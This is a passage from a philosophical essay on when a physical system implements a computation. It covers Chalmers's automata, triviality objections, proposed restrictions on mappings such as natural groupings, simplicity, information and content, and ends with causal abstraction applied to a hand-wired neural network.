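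Another objection is one of principle. Mallah (2014), in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, argues that a definition of implementation shouldn't refer to space, just as it shouldn't refer to energy, because implementation is a mathematical notion that should apply whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. For neural networks, the practical problem is more pressing. Under the region rule, a network that spreads B1 and B2 across many of the same neurons could not implement M, however closely its behaviour under interventions matched the circuit's.

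Chalmers accepts that a weaker form of independence might be enough, and he suggests a two-stage definition for virtual memory. First, the hardware implements a large automaton whose components are the memory cells and the pointers, each with its own region. Second, a purely mathematical rule relates this automaton to the original, such as "B1 is the content of whichever cell the first pointer names". The definition then still applies when the variable moves to a different cell.

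Software that runs on other software needs the same treatment. An emulator is a program that imitates another machine. When a laptop emulates an old games console, the console's registers exist only as numbers in the laptop's memory, and the console's program is a further step removed from the hardware. Mallah proposes that if a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements a second, then the system also implements the second.

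This seems right for emulators, but it moves the original problem to the second stage. If any mathematical rule may connect the two automata, we can take a large automaton that merely records its inputs and define B1 as "the value that M would have after these inputs". Hardware that meets the region rule for the recorder would then also count as implementing M. Chalmers says that the burden falls on the relation between the automata, which is easier to study than a physical system because it involves no causation in matter, but that relation still needs its own restriction.

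### A system that copies itself into every part

Separate regions block the input-memory construction in its simple form. Suppose an automaton has three components, and at each step the first takes the value of the second, the second that of the third, and the third that of the first. Each part of the physical system keeps its own record of the inputs, so on input I the records a, b and c become aI, bI and cI. If b stands for 0, aI must also stand for 0, because the first component takes the second's value. But if the second part had held a record that stands for 1, the first part would still have gone to aI, which would then have to stand for 1. A mapping can give aI only one value, so no mapping meets both requirements.

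Chalmers found a way around this, using a system in which every part records the previous states of all the parts. If the parts are in states a, b and c and the input is I, each part goes into state abcI. Each part then contains the complete history, so an earlier change to any part would affect the current state of all of them. We can therefore work out what state each of the automaton's components would be in after that history, and map each part's state to the correct value. This mapping satisfies all the strong conditionals and gives each component its own region. Taken literally, the account implies that this system implements any automaton with three components, provided that it also has the right outputs.

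The records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times as long as at the start. If each symbol took one atom, a record that began with one symbol would by step 168 need more atoms than the roughly 10^80 in the observable universe.

Chalmers argues that every construction of this sort must grow in the same way. With n components that each have k possible values, every part must be able to distinguish k^n combinations after one step and k^(n²) after two. The space needed grows by a factor of n at each step. An automaton complex enough to describe a brain would have far more than three components, and Chalmers estimates that a false implementation of it would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton does so because its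 parts depend on one another in the right way.

This answer can satisfy someone who only fears that rocks and walls run word processors, because no rock has this structure. But a definition should also explain why the copying system would not be carrying out the algorithm, and the system's size explains only why nobody will ever meet one. Chalmers thinks such a system should not count, because it lacks the right causal structure, and he admits that his definition fails to capture what is missing.

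### False implementations of ordinary size

The growth also takes time, so it offers no protection against short computations. Mallah gives the example of a weighing scale. We take a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the last, and let the presence or absence of each weight stand for a binary digit. Every combination gives a different total, so the position of the pointer shows which weights are on the scale. We map every position that corresponds to a prime number to 1, and every other position to 0. The weights and the pointer are all in different places, so the mapping satisfies the region rule. Under this mapping, the scale tests for primes in one step.

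Twenty weights would be impractical, because if the lightest is one gram, the heaviest is more than half a tonne. But with eight weights the heaviest is only 128 grams, and the scale would still "test" every number up to 255.

The lookup table for the same-or-different task raises the same problem without any weights. Under the mapping that used the selected cell, B1 and B2 both depended on the whole bank of sixteen cells, which the region rule excludes. But suppose the device first holds the four address digits in four small switches, called latches, and reads out the cell at the next step. We can then take the first two latches as the part for B1 and the last two as the part for B2, counting 00 and 11 as 1 in each part and 01 and 10 as 0. The parts are in different regions, they take the right values for every input, and the output depends on them as it should in all four combinations.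 The device therefore meets Chalmers's condition for implementing M, although nothing in it compares A1 with A2.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that automata with finite lists and no inputs still have trivial implementations like those Chalmers introduced the lists to avoid. This matters to Chalmers because he wanted his automata to work without inputs. He considers a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and argues that the parts of the person's brain depend on each other in complex ways, which is enough to distinguish the brain from a clock and a dial.

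Chalmers considered two repairs but didn't work out either in detail. The first would require a uniform causal mechanism for each formal transition. The copying system lacks one because a single transition of the automaton corresponds to a vast number of unrelated physical transitions, one for each history. The second is a rule about causal relevance, which he had also considered for the input memory.

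Requiring causal relevance would exclude an idle tape but not the table's latches, since they determine which cell the device reads. Requiring uniformity looks more promising. When B1 and B2 are both 1, the table's output comes from one of four separate cells, at the addresses 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111, each with its own stored answer, while in a chip with M's wiring one gate handles all four cases. But a strict uniformity requirement would cause trouble for real computers, because a processor may fetch the same value from a fast local store on one occasion and from main memory on another.

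Mallah instead proposes two rules that restrict information. First, the physical state of a part must not carry more information about the earlier values that produced it than the formal value does. In M, B1 = 1 means that the first two digits match, but not whether they were 00 or 11. The B1 wire in a chip carries no more information than this, but the latches record exactly which digits they were, so the table fails. The pointer of the scale and the copying system fail for the same reason. Second, the physical variables behind one component must not carry information about the current values of the others. This rule replaces the region rule without mentioning space.

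These rules address the defect directly, since the false implementations all depend on a mapping that does the calculation using information the formal state should have discarded. But the rules can be too strict. Taken literally, the first rule would exclude a chip whose exact output voltage depended slightly on which digits had produced it. Mallah's own example is a grid of bits with exactly one switched on. That bit's row and column seem to be independent, but both depend on the whole grid, so he adds a provision to allow such cases.

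### Generality and the mapping relation

Chalmers intended his automata to cover every kind of computation. To find out what it takes to implement a Turing machine, for example, we rewrite the machine as a combinatorial-state automaton. One component gives the state of the head, which reads and writes the symbols. Each square of the tape has its own component, which gives the square's symbol and whether the head is there. He says programs in languages such as Pascal are harder to translate but that the principle is the same. Some choices in the translation are arbitrary, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one step or two, and he thinks little depends on them.

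Sprevak's first of three challenges is that translating a method into a combinatorial-state automaton loses features of the original. A Turing machine separates its control, in the head, from its data, on the tape, but the translation puts both in one long list. To get from square 1 to the symbol on square 15,000, the head must pass over every square in between, whereas a combinatorial-state automaton may let any component depend directly on any other. We could label some components as data and forbid the direct connections, but Sprevak replies that this rebuilds the Turing machine inside the other formalism, and that different computers would need incompatible labels. Models in cognitive science vary even more. For example, MOSAIC, a model of motor control, changes continuously and has no common clock.

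Brown likewise objects that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly, because they can perform any computation in a single step. For example, if the components hold ten numbers, a rule can put them in order in one step without specifying either quicksort or mergesort. Miłkowski (2011) adds that explanations of behaviour need facts about timing, which the abstract automaton leaves out.

Chalmers's account partly answers the challenge. He allows the rules to specify local dependence, so a translated Turing machine can have squares that respond only to their neighbours and the head. We can also write quicksort as an automaton with its intermediate steps as separate transitions, and a system that sorts in one step would not implement that automaton. But the choice of basic operations has to come from the original algorithm, because the translation doesn't supply it. The challenge therefore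 shows that Chalmers's automata are not a complete theory of algorithms. It is a weaker objection to the idea, which Sprevak endorses, that differences in the algorithm need matching differences in the physical system.

Sprevak's second challenge concerns the mapping itself. A mapping relates physical states to abstract ones, which seems to commit us to the existence of mathematical objects. If mappings depend on minds, then so does implementation, and a theory that explains minds by implementation is circular. Chalmers excludes meaning from his account partly because it is poorly understood, and Sprevak asks why the same standard should not apply to mappings.

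One possible reply uses Chalmers's remark that a computation is simply an abstract specification of causal organization. The twelve conditionals for M can be stated as claims that a device has two regions, that the states of each fall into two classes, and that these classes affect one another and the output in certain ways. None of these claims refers to an observer. They do refer to classes of states, but so does most of physics, and the existence of mathematical objects is not a special problem for implementation.

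The third challenge is that the region rule fails to block triviality. Sprevak divides part of an open physical system into several regions that touch. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any finite-state automaton. If we treat whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs, and map these freely, the regions together seem to implement any combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak says the strong conditionals aren't hard to add.

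This last step looks doubtful. Where one component depends on another, its region would have to behave differently if the other's region had been in a different state. A clock in each region won't provide this, because a clock runs the same way whatever its neighbours do. If each region instead records everything that its neighbours do, it must record their records too, and the growth that Chalmers calculated returns. The copying system, the scale and the table with latches are better evidence that the region rule admits too much. Sprevak himself prefers to say what the parts represent, which would bring in the notion of meaning that Chalmers wanted to avoid.

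### Grouping the states of a part

The region rule restricts where a component's value may be, but it leaves us free to group the states within that region. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, considers this the central weakness. In a passage Shagrir quotes, he warns that without restrictions on grouping, even simple finite systems might implement complex and infinite computations. In an extreme case, Christopher Moore proved in 1990 that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can carry out the computations of a universal Turing machine, with the whole tape coded in the digits of the particle's position.

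As Shagrir describes it, Scheutz's remedy starts from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already sorts physical states into types. Relative to that sorting, one automaton captures the system's entire causal structure. The system implements a second automaton only if the second is no more complex than the first, which means roughly that everything that implements the first also implements the second. A rock might still implement something complicated relative to quantum mechanics, but it would implement only very simple automata relative to a theory of medium-sized objects.

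Engineers can choose a theory by considering what a device is for. Shagrir points out that someone who wants to explain minds by computation doesn't have that freedom. It would be circular to choose a fine-grained theory for brains and a coarse one for rocks because only brains have minds. Chalmers's doubts about natural and unnatural states give him a similar reason not to restrict the groupings directly. His suggestion about uniform mechanisms would restrict some groupings indirectly, by requiring the members of a group to act in the same way.

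Scheutz's definition also has a drawback that matters for lookup tables. It can't distinguish between certain systems with different internal structures if they are bisimilar, which means that each can match the other step by step. If matching concerns only inputs and outputs, M and the table with latches are bisimilar, because any setting of the latches can be paired with a state of M that leads to the same answers from then on. Scheutz accepts that computational complexity and causal complexity can differ in this way, but it makes the definition unsuitable for determining whether a device compares the pairs or looks up the answer.

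### An objective relation with many answers

On Chalmers's conditions, every physical system implements at least the automaton with a single state that never changes, and a system that implements a complex automaton also implements many simpler ones. This is compatible with his view that implementation is objective, because whether each automaton's conditionals hold depends only on the system's parts and how they affect one another. Mallah compares this to one person describing a ball as round and another describing it as rubber, when neither property depends on who is looking.

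Shagrir accepts this and shows that the automata may be equally complex. He imagines a gate with three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). It gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a middle output in all other cases. What it implements depends on where we divide 0 from 1:

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
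|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The gate computes AND if the division is at 5 volts and OR if it is at 2.5 volts. Both mappings use the same wires, group neighbouring voltages and support the strong conditionals, so neither looks contrived in the way Putnam's mappings do. Shagrir combines such gates with others to build large circuits that implement two different automata with equal numbers of gates. Both descriptions of the gate follow from a fuller one with three values, but this doesn't make either of them false.

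Chalmers can accept these circuits, because they don't imply that every physical system implements every algorithm. They do limit his account, though. We can use it to show that a device implements a certain algorithm and that most devices don't, but to show that the device doesn't also implement a given rival, we need separate evidence that the rival's conditionals fail.

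## Further restrictions on which mappings count

Chalmers's account leaves people free to group the physical states within a region, so it still counts the lookup table with latches as a copy of circuit M and the weighing scale as a prime tester. A good restriction would keep real computers but exclude the lookup table and the scale, along with the tape that lets a machine printing only zeros pass as a prime tester.

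### Natural groupings and swaps

The most direct remedy is to allow only natural groupings, so that physical states can stand for the same formal state only if they are physically similar. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued for such a restriction in *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009). Rescorla (2014), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, reports that Chalmers has since tentatively agreed that the idea is attractive.

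Putnam's rock clearly fails this test. The scale fails because the pointer positions for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are scattered among the others. The table with latches also fails, because its mapping groups 00 with 11, which differ in both latches, but separates 00 from 01, which differ in only one.

However, some real chips use this grouping. Chips in bank cards often hide a secret bit from eavesdroppers by splitting it between two cells. The chip puts a random bit in one cell and sets the other so that, for example, the two match when the secret bit is 1 and differ when it is 0. Someone who measures only one cell learns nothing about the secret bit. On this chip 00 and 11 both stand for 1, as in the mapping for the latches. A defender of natural groupings could reply that matching is a physical resemblance, but then the grouping used for the latches would also count as natural.

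Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, defines the required resemblance between physical states by what the states do. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if both map to it in the usual way and swapping them, with no later adjustment to the system's input and output devices, would leave the pattern of the system's possible histories unchanged.

Schiller applies this to an example of Godfrey-Smith's, in which a bucket of sea water works as a vending machine. A can of cola costs 15 cents and the machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, so it needs three states, for having received nothing, 5 cents or 10 cents towards the next can. Every coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before and makes its own pattern of ripples. A designer who knew the water in enormous detail could build a reader that responds correctly to each pattern, by giving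 nothing, a can, or a can and 5 cents in change. Suppose we then swap two of the water's states that both count as "10 cents". The next coin makes ripples that the designer didn't prepare for, and the reader needs rebuilding. When a real vending machine has received 10 cents, small differences in its physical state don't affect what it does next.

The constraint adds less than this example suggests. If two states lead to the same outputs and to equivalent later states, swapping them can't change the pattern. Schiller replies to this objection that the bucket's outputs are the same only because the reader treats different ripples alike. But this reply doesn't apply to devices whose physical outputs already match. If we swap the latch settings 00 and 11, the table might read cell 1101 instead of cell 0001, and both contain 0. The other pairs of swapped cells also have matching contents, so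 the table with latches satisfies the constraint. The machine with the tape satisfies it too, because it prints zero whatever the tape contains.

The constraint may also exclude too much. After a stroke, healthy neurons sometimes take over a job from damaged ones, and a state of the old circuit would not work in the new one. Schiller replies that the brain before the stroke and the brain after it are two related systems that implement the same computation. A computer made of silicon and one made of tin cans and string can't swap states either, so Schiller applies the constraint only within a single system. These replies deal with the counterexamples, but they depend on some other way to tell when one system has become another. In a brain that ages gradually, there is no obvious point at which this happens.

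### How much work the mapping may do

More generally, the mapping in each false implementation does part of the calculation. One proposed remedy is to require that people be able to state the mapping before the run and independently of it. An engineer can do this for a processor because each bit has a known location, a voltage above a certain level counts as 1, and the rule stays the same whatever program the processor runs. Putnam's mapping doesn't meet this requirement because we need to know which states the rock will pass through before we can sort them into a and b.

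A physicist who could predict the rock's states might still write Putnam's mapping down in advance, so the rule should also require one mapping to work for every input. Even with this requirement, the rule admits the machine with the tape, because its mapping covers every input, although anyone who applied that mapping would have to do the divisions. The rule would be too strict if it required that someone had already stated the mapping, because nobody has done so for a brain.

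Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, judges a mapping by its complexity. On this account, an interpretation of a system is a pair of functions. One maps the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, such as pressing its keys. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have true counterparts in the system. Among interpretations that meet this condition, simpler ones are better. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, describes the measure as algorithmic simplicity, which usually means the length of the shortest program that could compute the mapping.

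By this measure, the engineer's rule for a processor stays short however long the processor runs. Putnam's mapping gets longer every minute, because each new group of states needs its own entry. The mapping for the latches is also short, since it needs only two comparisons. But the same device has an even simpler interpretation, in which the latches hold four digits and the device looks up the answer. The criterion therefore correctly favours the lookup table over M.

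A ranking by complexity doesn't set a limit on how complex a mapping may be. It also depends on the programming language used to write the mapping. The choice of language makes little difference for long programs, but it could reverse the ranking for a circuit with three gates. Schweizer considers the criterion useful for comparing interpretations, but only as a practical standard that comes in degrees, not as a test of what a system "really" implements.

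A short program can also take a lot of work to run. A program that tests for primes by trial division takes only a few lines, so the tape's mapping is fairly simple even though applying it takes a great deal of work. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) limits the work of applying the mapping instead of the mapping's length. He considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To use the waterfall this way, someone would have to encode a chess position in the water at the top, let the water fall, and decode a move from the water at the bottom. Aaronson argues that the claim has content only if we can do the encoding and decoding with fewer computational resources than we would need to play chess. He conjectures that any program that played chess with the waterfall's help could be replaced by an equally good one that needed similar time and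 memory and didn't use the waterfall, which would mean that the waterfall contributes nothing. With a chess computer, typing in a position and reading the reply takes a tiny fraction of the work needed to choose the move.

This explains well what is wrong with the waterfall, but it concerns inputs and outputs. The table with latches takes ordinary digits and gives ordinary answers, so neither needs decoding. The extra work is in the mapping to B1 and B2, which does two of M's three comparisons. We could extend Aaronson's limit to every step and require that reading off an internal value be easier than calculating it from the values before it. This would exclude the latches and the tape. It would also exclude the bank card's chip if the hidden bit were the result of a comparison, because recovering that bit takes a comparison too. Aaronson's argument concerns how effort grows as problems get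 larger, so it is a poor guide to single steps this small.

### What a system is for and what its states record

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account starts from the system instead of the mapping. A mechanism is a set of organized parts that together do something, as the heart's chambers and valves pump blood. On Piccinini's account, a mechanism computes if it has the function of manipulating vehicles according to a rule. Vehicles are the physical states or structures that carry values. The rule must depend only on differences between vehicles, so the same computation could take place in another material.

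This excludes rocks and buckets of water, which have no such function. The scale's function is to weigh things, not to test for primes. The table with latches is a computing mechanism, but its designer gave the latches the function of holding digits and gave no part the function of comparing them. If the mapping has to match the parts' functions, the table doesn't implement M.

The main drawback is that this requires a theory of functions. If a function depends on a system's history, a calculator that formed by accident would not compute, even if it were physically identical to one from a factory. Piccinini avoids this by tying functions to what a system regularly contributes to the goals of organisms, so an accidental calculator that people use would compute. But whether a device computes then depends partly on facts outside it. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically*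 raises a more general objection, that the notion of mechanism is neither fundamental nor general enough to explain what makes something a physical computer. Schweizer objects that mechanists build features of a good explanation into the definition of implementation.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini later combined mappings with physical conditions in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account requires that, as a system changes, its physical states carry exactly as much information about the computation as the formal states they map to. Mallah's similar rule requires only that a part's physical state not reveal more about earlier values than the formal value does.

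The condition handles the test cases well. Putnam's rock fails because its exact state would reveal how many steps have passed, whereas A or B alone would not. The latches and the scale also fail because they reveal too much, as they did under Mallah's rule. The bank card's chip passes, although its states are grouped in the same way as those of the latches. If its hidden bit records whether two digits match, and the random bit is new each time, the two cells together reveal whether the digits match and nothing else about them. The condition therefore distinguishes the chip from the latches, whereas requiring natural groupings or limiting the mapping's work treats them alike.

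The difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the physical states. Suppose that the B1 wire in a real chip carries 4.99 volts after the digits 00 and 5.01 volts after 11. If we describe the voltage to two decimal places, we can tell from the wire which digits came in, and the chip fails the restriction. We could ignore differences too small for the rest of the chip to respond to. This seems right for the wire, but whether the chip meets the restriction would then depend on how the later parts use the voltage as well as on how much information it carries.

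### What the states represent

According to the semantic view, a physical system implements an algorithm only if its states represent something. Rescorla lists Shagrir and Sprevak among the philosophers who have held this view. As a restriction on mappings, it would allow us to group physical states only if they represent the same thing.

Most rocks and walls represent nothing, so on the semantic view they implement nothing. The scale's pointer represents a weight, and each latch in the table represents a digit, but no part of the table represents that the first two digits match. These results depend on where the content comes from. If observers can assign any meaning they like, the semantic view excludes no more than the simple mapping account does. Its defenders therefore need a theory of content, which should also explain how a state can represent something falsely.

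Rescorla argues that the semantic view is too strict, using a simple elevator as a counterexample. The elevator serves two floors and has buttons for opening and closing the door and for going up and down. It has four states, one for each combination of floor and open or closed door. One instruction is that if the door is closed on the first floor and someone presses "up", the elevator goes to the second floor with its door closed. An ordinary elevator can follow these instructions even if its states represent nothing. A defender of the semantic view could reply, plausibly for many elevators, that the controller inside represents the current floor, but Rescorla states the algorithm only in terms of doors, floors and buttons.

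Rescorla does accept that content matters for algorithms whose instructions mention it. Euclid's method tells a machine to replace a number with a remainder, and he thinks a machine can do this only if its states represent numbers. He imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Given the numerals 115 and 20, both produce the numeral 15:

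| | What "115" means | What "20" means | What "15" means | Correct remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | 115 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Base 13 | 187 | 26 | 18 | 5 |

According to Rescorla, only the first machine implements Euclid's method, although the two machines are internally identical. One could object that both machines carry out the same operations on numerals, which the societies merely read differently. Rescorla replies that computer scientists would then have to rewrite many of their algorithms, since an instruction such as "add 1" doesn't specify a notation. Both descriptions seem legitimate. The choice between them doesn't affect whether a device compares two pairs of shapes or looks up the answer, because that difference is inside the device.

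### Whether content can settle what a gate computes

Restricting mappings by content seems most useful for Shagrir's gate, which has three voltage ranges. The gate computes AND if only voltages above 5 volts count as 1, and OR if voltages from 2.5 to 5 volts also count as 1. Both groupings are natural, and the two mappings are equally simple because they differ only in a number, so neither naturalness nor simplicity favors one over the other.

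We can't remove the ambiguity by putting the gate in a larger circuit and requiring the same division of voltages everywhere. Shagrir adds a second kind of gate, which gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if at least one input is low, and a middle output otherwise. This gate computes AND on either division. Four gates in a row that alternate between the two kinds, starting with the new one, compute AND, AND, AND, AND if the division is at 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR if it is at 2.5 volts. If both inputs to the new gate are 3 volts, its output might also be 3 volts, and this single event is "0 and 0 give 0" if the division is at 5 volts and "1 and 1 give 1" if it is at 2.5 volts.

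The robust mapping account seems to reject both descriptions of the original gate. Each description uses one formal value for two ranges of voltage, so it leaves out which range the voltage was in. Only a description with three values matches the physical information exactly. Requiring an exact match removes the ambiguity, but it also implies that the gate doesn't compute AND, even if a manufacturer sold it as an AND gate and customers used it successfully as one.

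Piccinini suggested in 2008 that we look at the task in which a computation takes part, including the external events that cause the internal ones. Suppose the gate takes input from two door sensors and controls a siren. Each sensor sends between 3 and 8 volts when its door is open and almost nothing when it is closed, and the siren sounds above 2.5 volts. Here it makes sense to say the gate computes OR, because the siren sounds if either door is open. Now suppose the same gate controls the lock of a bank vault, which opens only above 5 volts. Each of two key switches sends 3 volts until a manager turns the key and 8 volts afterwards. The gate now computes AND, because the lock opens only if both managers turn their keys.

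We can describe these cases in terms of content by saying that 3 volts represents an open door in one device and an unturned key in the other. But the way the sensors, switches, siren and lock respond to voltages already determines how to group the voltages, so it isn't clear that content adds anything. Shagrir points out that connecting the gate to the outside world doesn't always determine the grouping. If the output drives a mechanical arm that stays still at low voltage, moves a little at middle voltage and moves a lot at high voltage, we can also group the arm's movements in two ways. And if we insist on particular physical movements, a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person.

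A statement of what the arm's movements mean could settle this case. If a small movement and a large one both mean "yes", the gate computes OR, and if only a large movement means "yes", it computes AND. This method works only if we already know what a gate's states mean. Engineers usually know because they choose the meanings, but researchers who study a brain usually don't, and they may have to find out what a circuit does before they can say what its states represent. Those who want to explain meaning by computation have a further problem, because a semantic condition assumes what they want to explain.

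Even after we agree on how to group the voltages, we still have to label the groups. *Computation in Context* uses a simpler circuit that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, and it computes OR if the labels are swapped. This ambiguity is less serious than the one in Shagrir's gate, where different groupings pick out different physical events. Here both labellings use the same groups, so we can translate any claim made with one labelling into a claim made with the other.

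### Views that refuse a single restriction

Rescorla doesn't think that we need one restriction for all algorithms. His theory, descriptivism, holds that a physical system implements a computational model just in case the model accurately describes it. He writes a model as ⟨S, I, δ, s₀⟩, where S is a set of states, I a set of inputs, δ a rule that gives the next state and s₀ the starting state. The model describes a system accurately under these conditions:

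- The system can be in every state in S and can receive every input in I.
- If the system were in state s and received input i, it would go to state δ(s, i).
- Unless something interferes or breaks, the system starts in s₀, if the model has a starting state.

This resembles Chalmers's definition, but the states in S can be specific physical conditions as well as positions in a pattern. In Rescorla's example, an architect orders an elevator, but the engineer builds a stationary cabin with a red light that goes on and off whenever an elevator would have changed floors. The engineer insists that the cabin implements the architect's model because it has the right causal pattern. On Rescorla's theory it doesn't, because one of the model's states is being on the second floor, and the cabin can't get there.

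Descriptivism explains why Searle's wall doesn't implement an elevator's algorithm. It is less helpful for models whose states are defined only by their place in the pattern. Rescorla concedes that these models still need restrictions, such as natural groupings, and says his theory can include them. He gives no general rule for finding the states that a model describes, and leaves this to scientific practice. He compares a model to a recipe. A recipe's words have meaning only because people use them in a certain way, but given that use, whether a cook added salt is an objective matter.

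Critics could object that a theory of implementation should explain this practice instead of relying on it. Rescorla replies that sciences manage without strict definitions of force, virus or interest rate. This is convincing for elevators, because engineers agree on what their diagrams describe. It is less convincing for a trained neural network, where researchers may agree on a model of the task but not on what in the network would count as one of the model's states.

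After comparing the triviality arguments, Sprevak also doubts that one theory of implementation is enough. He argues that defeating these arguments always leaves a theory with some drawback, and he tentatively proposes pluralism about implementation. On this view, an engineer who tests a chip and a psychologist who explains a child's judgement could rely on different conditions, and neither would be mistaken. They would still need to say which conditions they were using, because otherwise their claims about what a system implements might seem to conflict when they didn't.

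*Computation in Context* makes this relativity part of the definition and compares implementation to counting. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say whether we are counting cards or packs. The same pile is both 52 cards and one pack, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because anyone who asks "how many?" has a unit in mind. Likewise, a system implements a model only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and gives each group a formal label.

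In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, André Curtis-Trudel accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that every system implements every model under some scheme, but he argues that people usually have good reasons to prefer some schemes over others. Chip designers build circuits with two stable states, one near 0 volts and the other at around 2 or 3 volts, and a scheme whose groupings didn't match these states would be useless to them. Neuroscientists prefer groupings that fit what they know about the structure of the brain. Curtis-Trudel doubts that sorting systems into those that compute and those that don't adds much to our understanding of computation.

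The comparison with counting works well for Putnam's rock, since nobody has a reason to use his scheme. The table with latches is harder, because a scheme that groups 00 with 11 predicts all sixteen answers correctly. We need a practical reason to reject that scheme, and repair work gives us one. If the table's cell at address 0000 fails, one answer changes, whereas in a chip with M's wiring, a fault in how the last gate handles two 1s changes four. An engineer who treated the table as M would look for the wrong kind of fault. This is a good reason to prefer the lookup description, but it comes from the device's causal structure, which is also what supporters of a stricter definition have in mind.

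Schweizer goes furthest and keeps the simple mapping account. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever formal structure turns out to underlie human thought. This would give the bucket a mind only if implementing the right structure were enough for having one, and Schweizer rejects that thesis, known as computational sufficiency. He argues that chemistry and geology have no comparable thesis, and that nobody expects a simple sufficient condition for being a brain or a tectonic plate.

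Schweizer still treats some mappings as better science than others. A computational explanation of the brain must use the brain's actual inputs and behaviour, and its formal steps must match the causal path between them. If the theory predicts a certain formal state next, neuroscientists should be able to check whether the brain enters the corresponding physical state. Schweizer calls a mapping that meets these conditions an explanatory/causal mapping.

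By this standard, many explanations in neuroscience are incomplete. One brain circuit turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. Scientists say it computes an integral, since adding up velocity over time gives position. But this identifies the function, not the algorithm, and Schweizer argues that without the intermediate steps it is unclear in what sense the circuit computes at all.

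For someone who wants to know which algorithm a brain or a network uses, Schweizer's position changes less than it first appears to. Most of the excluded mappings remain excluded, but as bad explanations instead of false implementations. The advantage is that we no longer need one definition to serve every purpose. The disadvantage is that "this system implements M" becomes almost empty by itself, and all the interest lies in whether the mapping meets the further conditions. Those conditions still have to separate the latches from a real comparison, and the proposed restrictions differ in how well they do it:

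| Restriction | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural groupings | Putnam's rock, the scale, the latches | Excludes chips that split a bit between two cells |
| Swapping | The bucket that sells cola | Admits the latches and the tape; needs a way to tell one system from its successor |
| Mapping stated in advance | Putnam's rock | Admits the tape and the latches |
| Simplicity | Mappings that need a new entry for each step | Ranks mappings without a cut-off; can't choose between AND and OR |
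| Limited work in the mapping | The waterfall; if extended to internal steps, also the tape and the latches | Works poorly for very small steps |
| Function of the mechanism | Rocks, buckets, the scale | Needs a theory of functions, which may depend on facts outside the device |
| Equal information | Putnam's rock, the scale, the latches | Depends on how finely we describe physical states |
| Content | Systems that represent nothing | Excludes simple elevators; circular if computation is supposed to explain meaning |

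## Implementation defined by causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues return to Chalmers's idea that a system implements an algorithm when its parts affect one another in the way the algorithm's components do. They describe both the system and the algorithm as causal models and ask whether the algorithm is a correct simplification of the system, a relation called causal abstraction. Physicists simplify in a similar way when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by the motion of each molecule. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) work out the mathematics of this relation for neural networks.

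Many kinds of algorithm fit this description. In a Turing machine, each square of the tape is a variable, and an intervention holds a square at one symbol so that the head can't change it. In Chalmers's automata, each component of the list is a variable. So we don't have to translate every algorithm into one format before asking what implements it, which makes Sprevak's first challenge to Chalmers less serious.

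### Mapping first or running first

Let L be a causal model of the physical system and H the algorithm. An exact transformation consists of two maps. The first, τ, takes values of all the system's variables to values of all the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, takes interventions on the system to interventions on the algorithm. Write L[i] for the system with intervention i in place, and let Run give the values that all the variables take when a model runs. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

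τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)]).

On the left, someone intervenes on the system, lets it run and maps the result. On the right, someone maps the intervention first and then runs the algorithm with it. The two results must be the same. The maps may skip some states of the system and some interventions on it, but every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it that we want to consider must have a counterpart in the system.

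The consistency test that Méloux and colleagues apply to mappings also compares these two routes, but only for ordinary runs. An exact transformation extends the comparison to runs in which someone intervenes on the system. How strict this requirement is depends on which interventions are listed. If the only one listed is to leave the system alone, Putnam's rock meets the requirement.

### A network wired by hand

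A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation that assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of the system's variables, with no overlap between sets. A rule for each set maps the values of its variables to a value of the algorithm's variable, and system variables outside every set are ignored. Chalmers similarly requires each component to have its own region, but here the variables in a set can be anywhere in space.

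Geiger and colleagues give an example for circuit M, the three XNOR gates that solve the same-or-different task. It is a small neural network whose connections they chose by hand. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The inputs X1 to X4 are the four digits, and the other units, relabelled here, follow these rules:

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
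- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2) and K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99 × K3 − 0.99 × K4)

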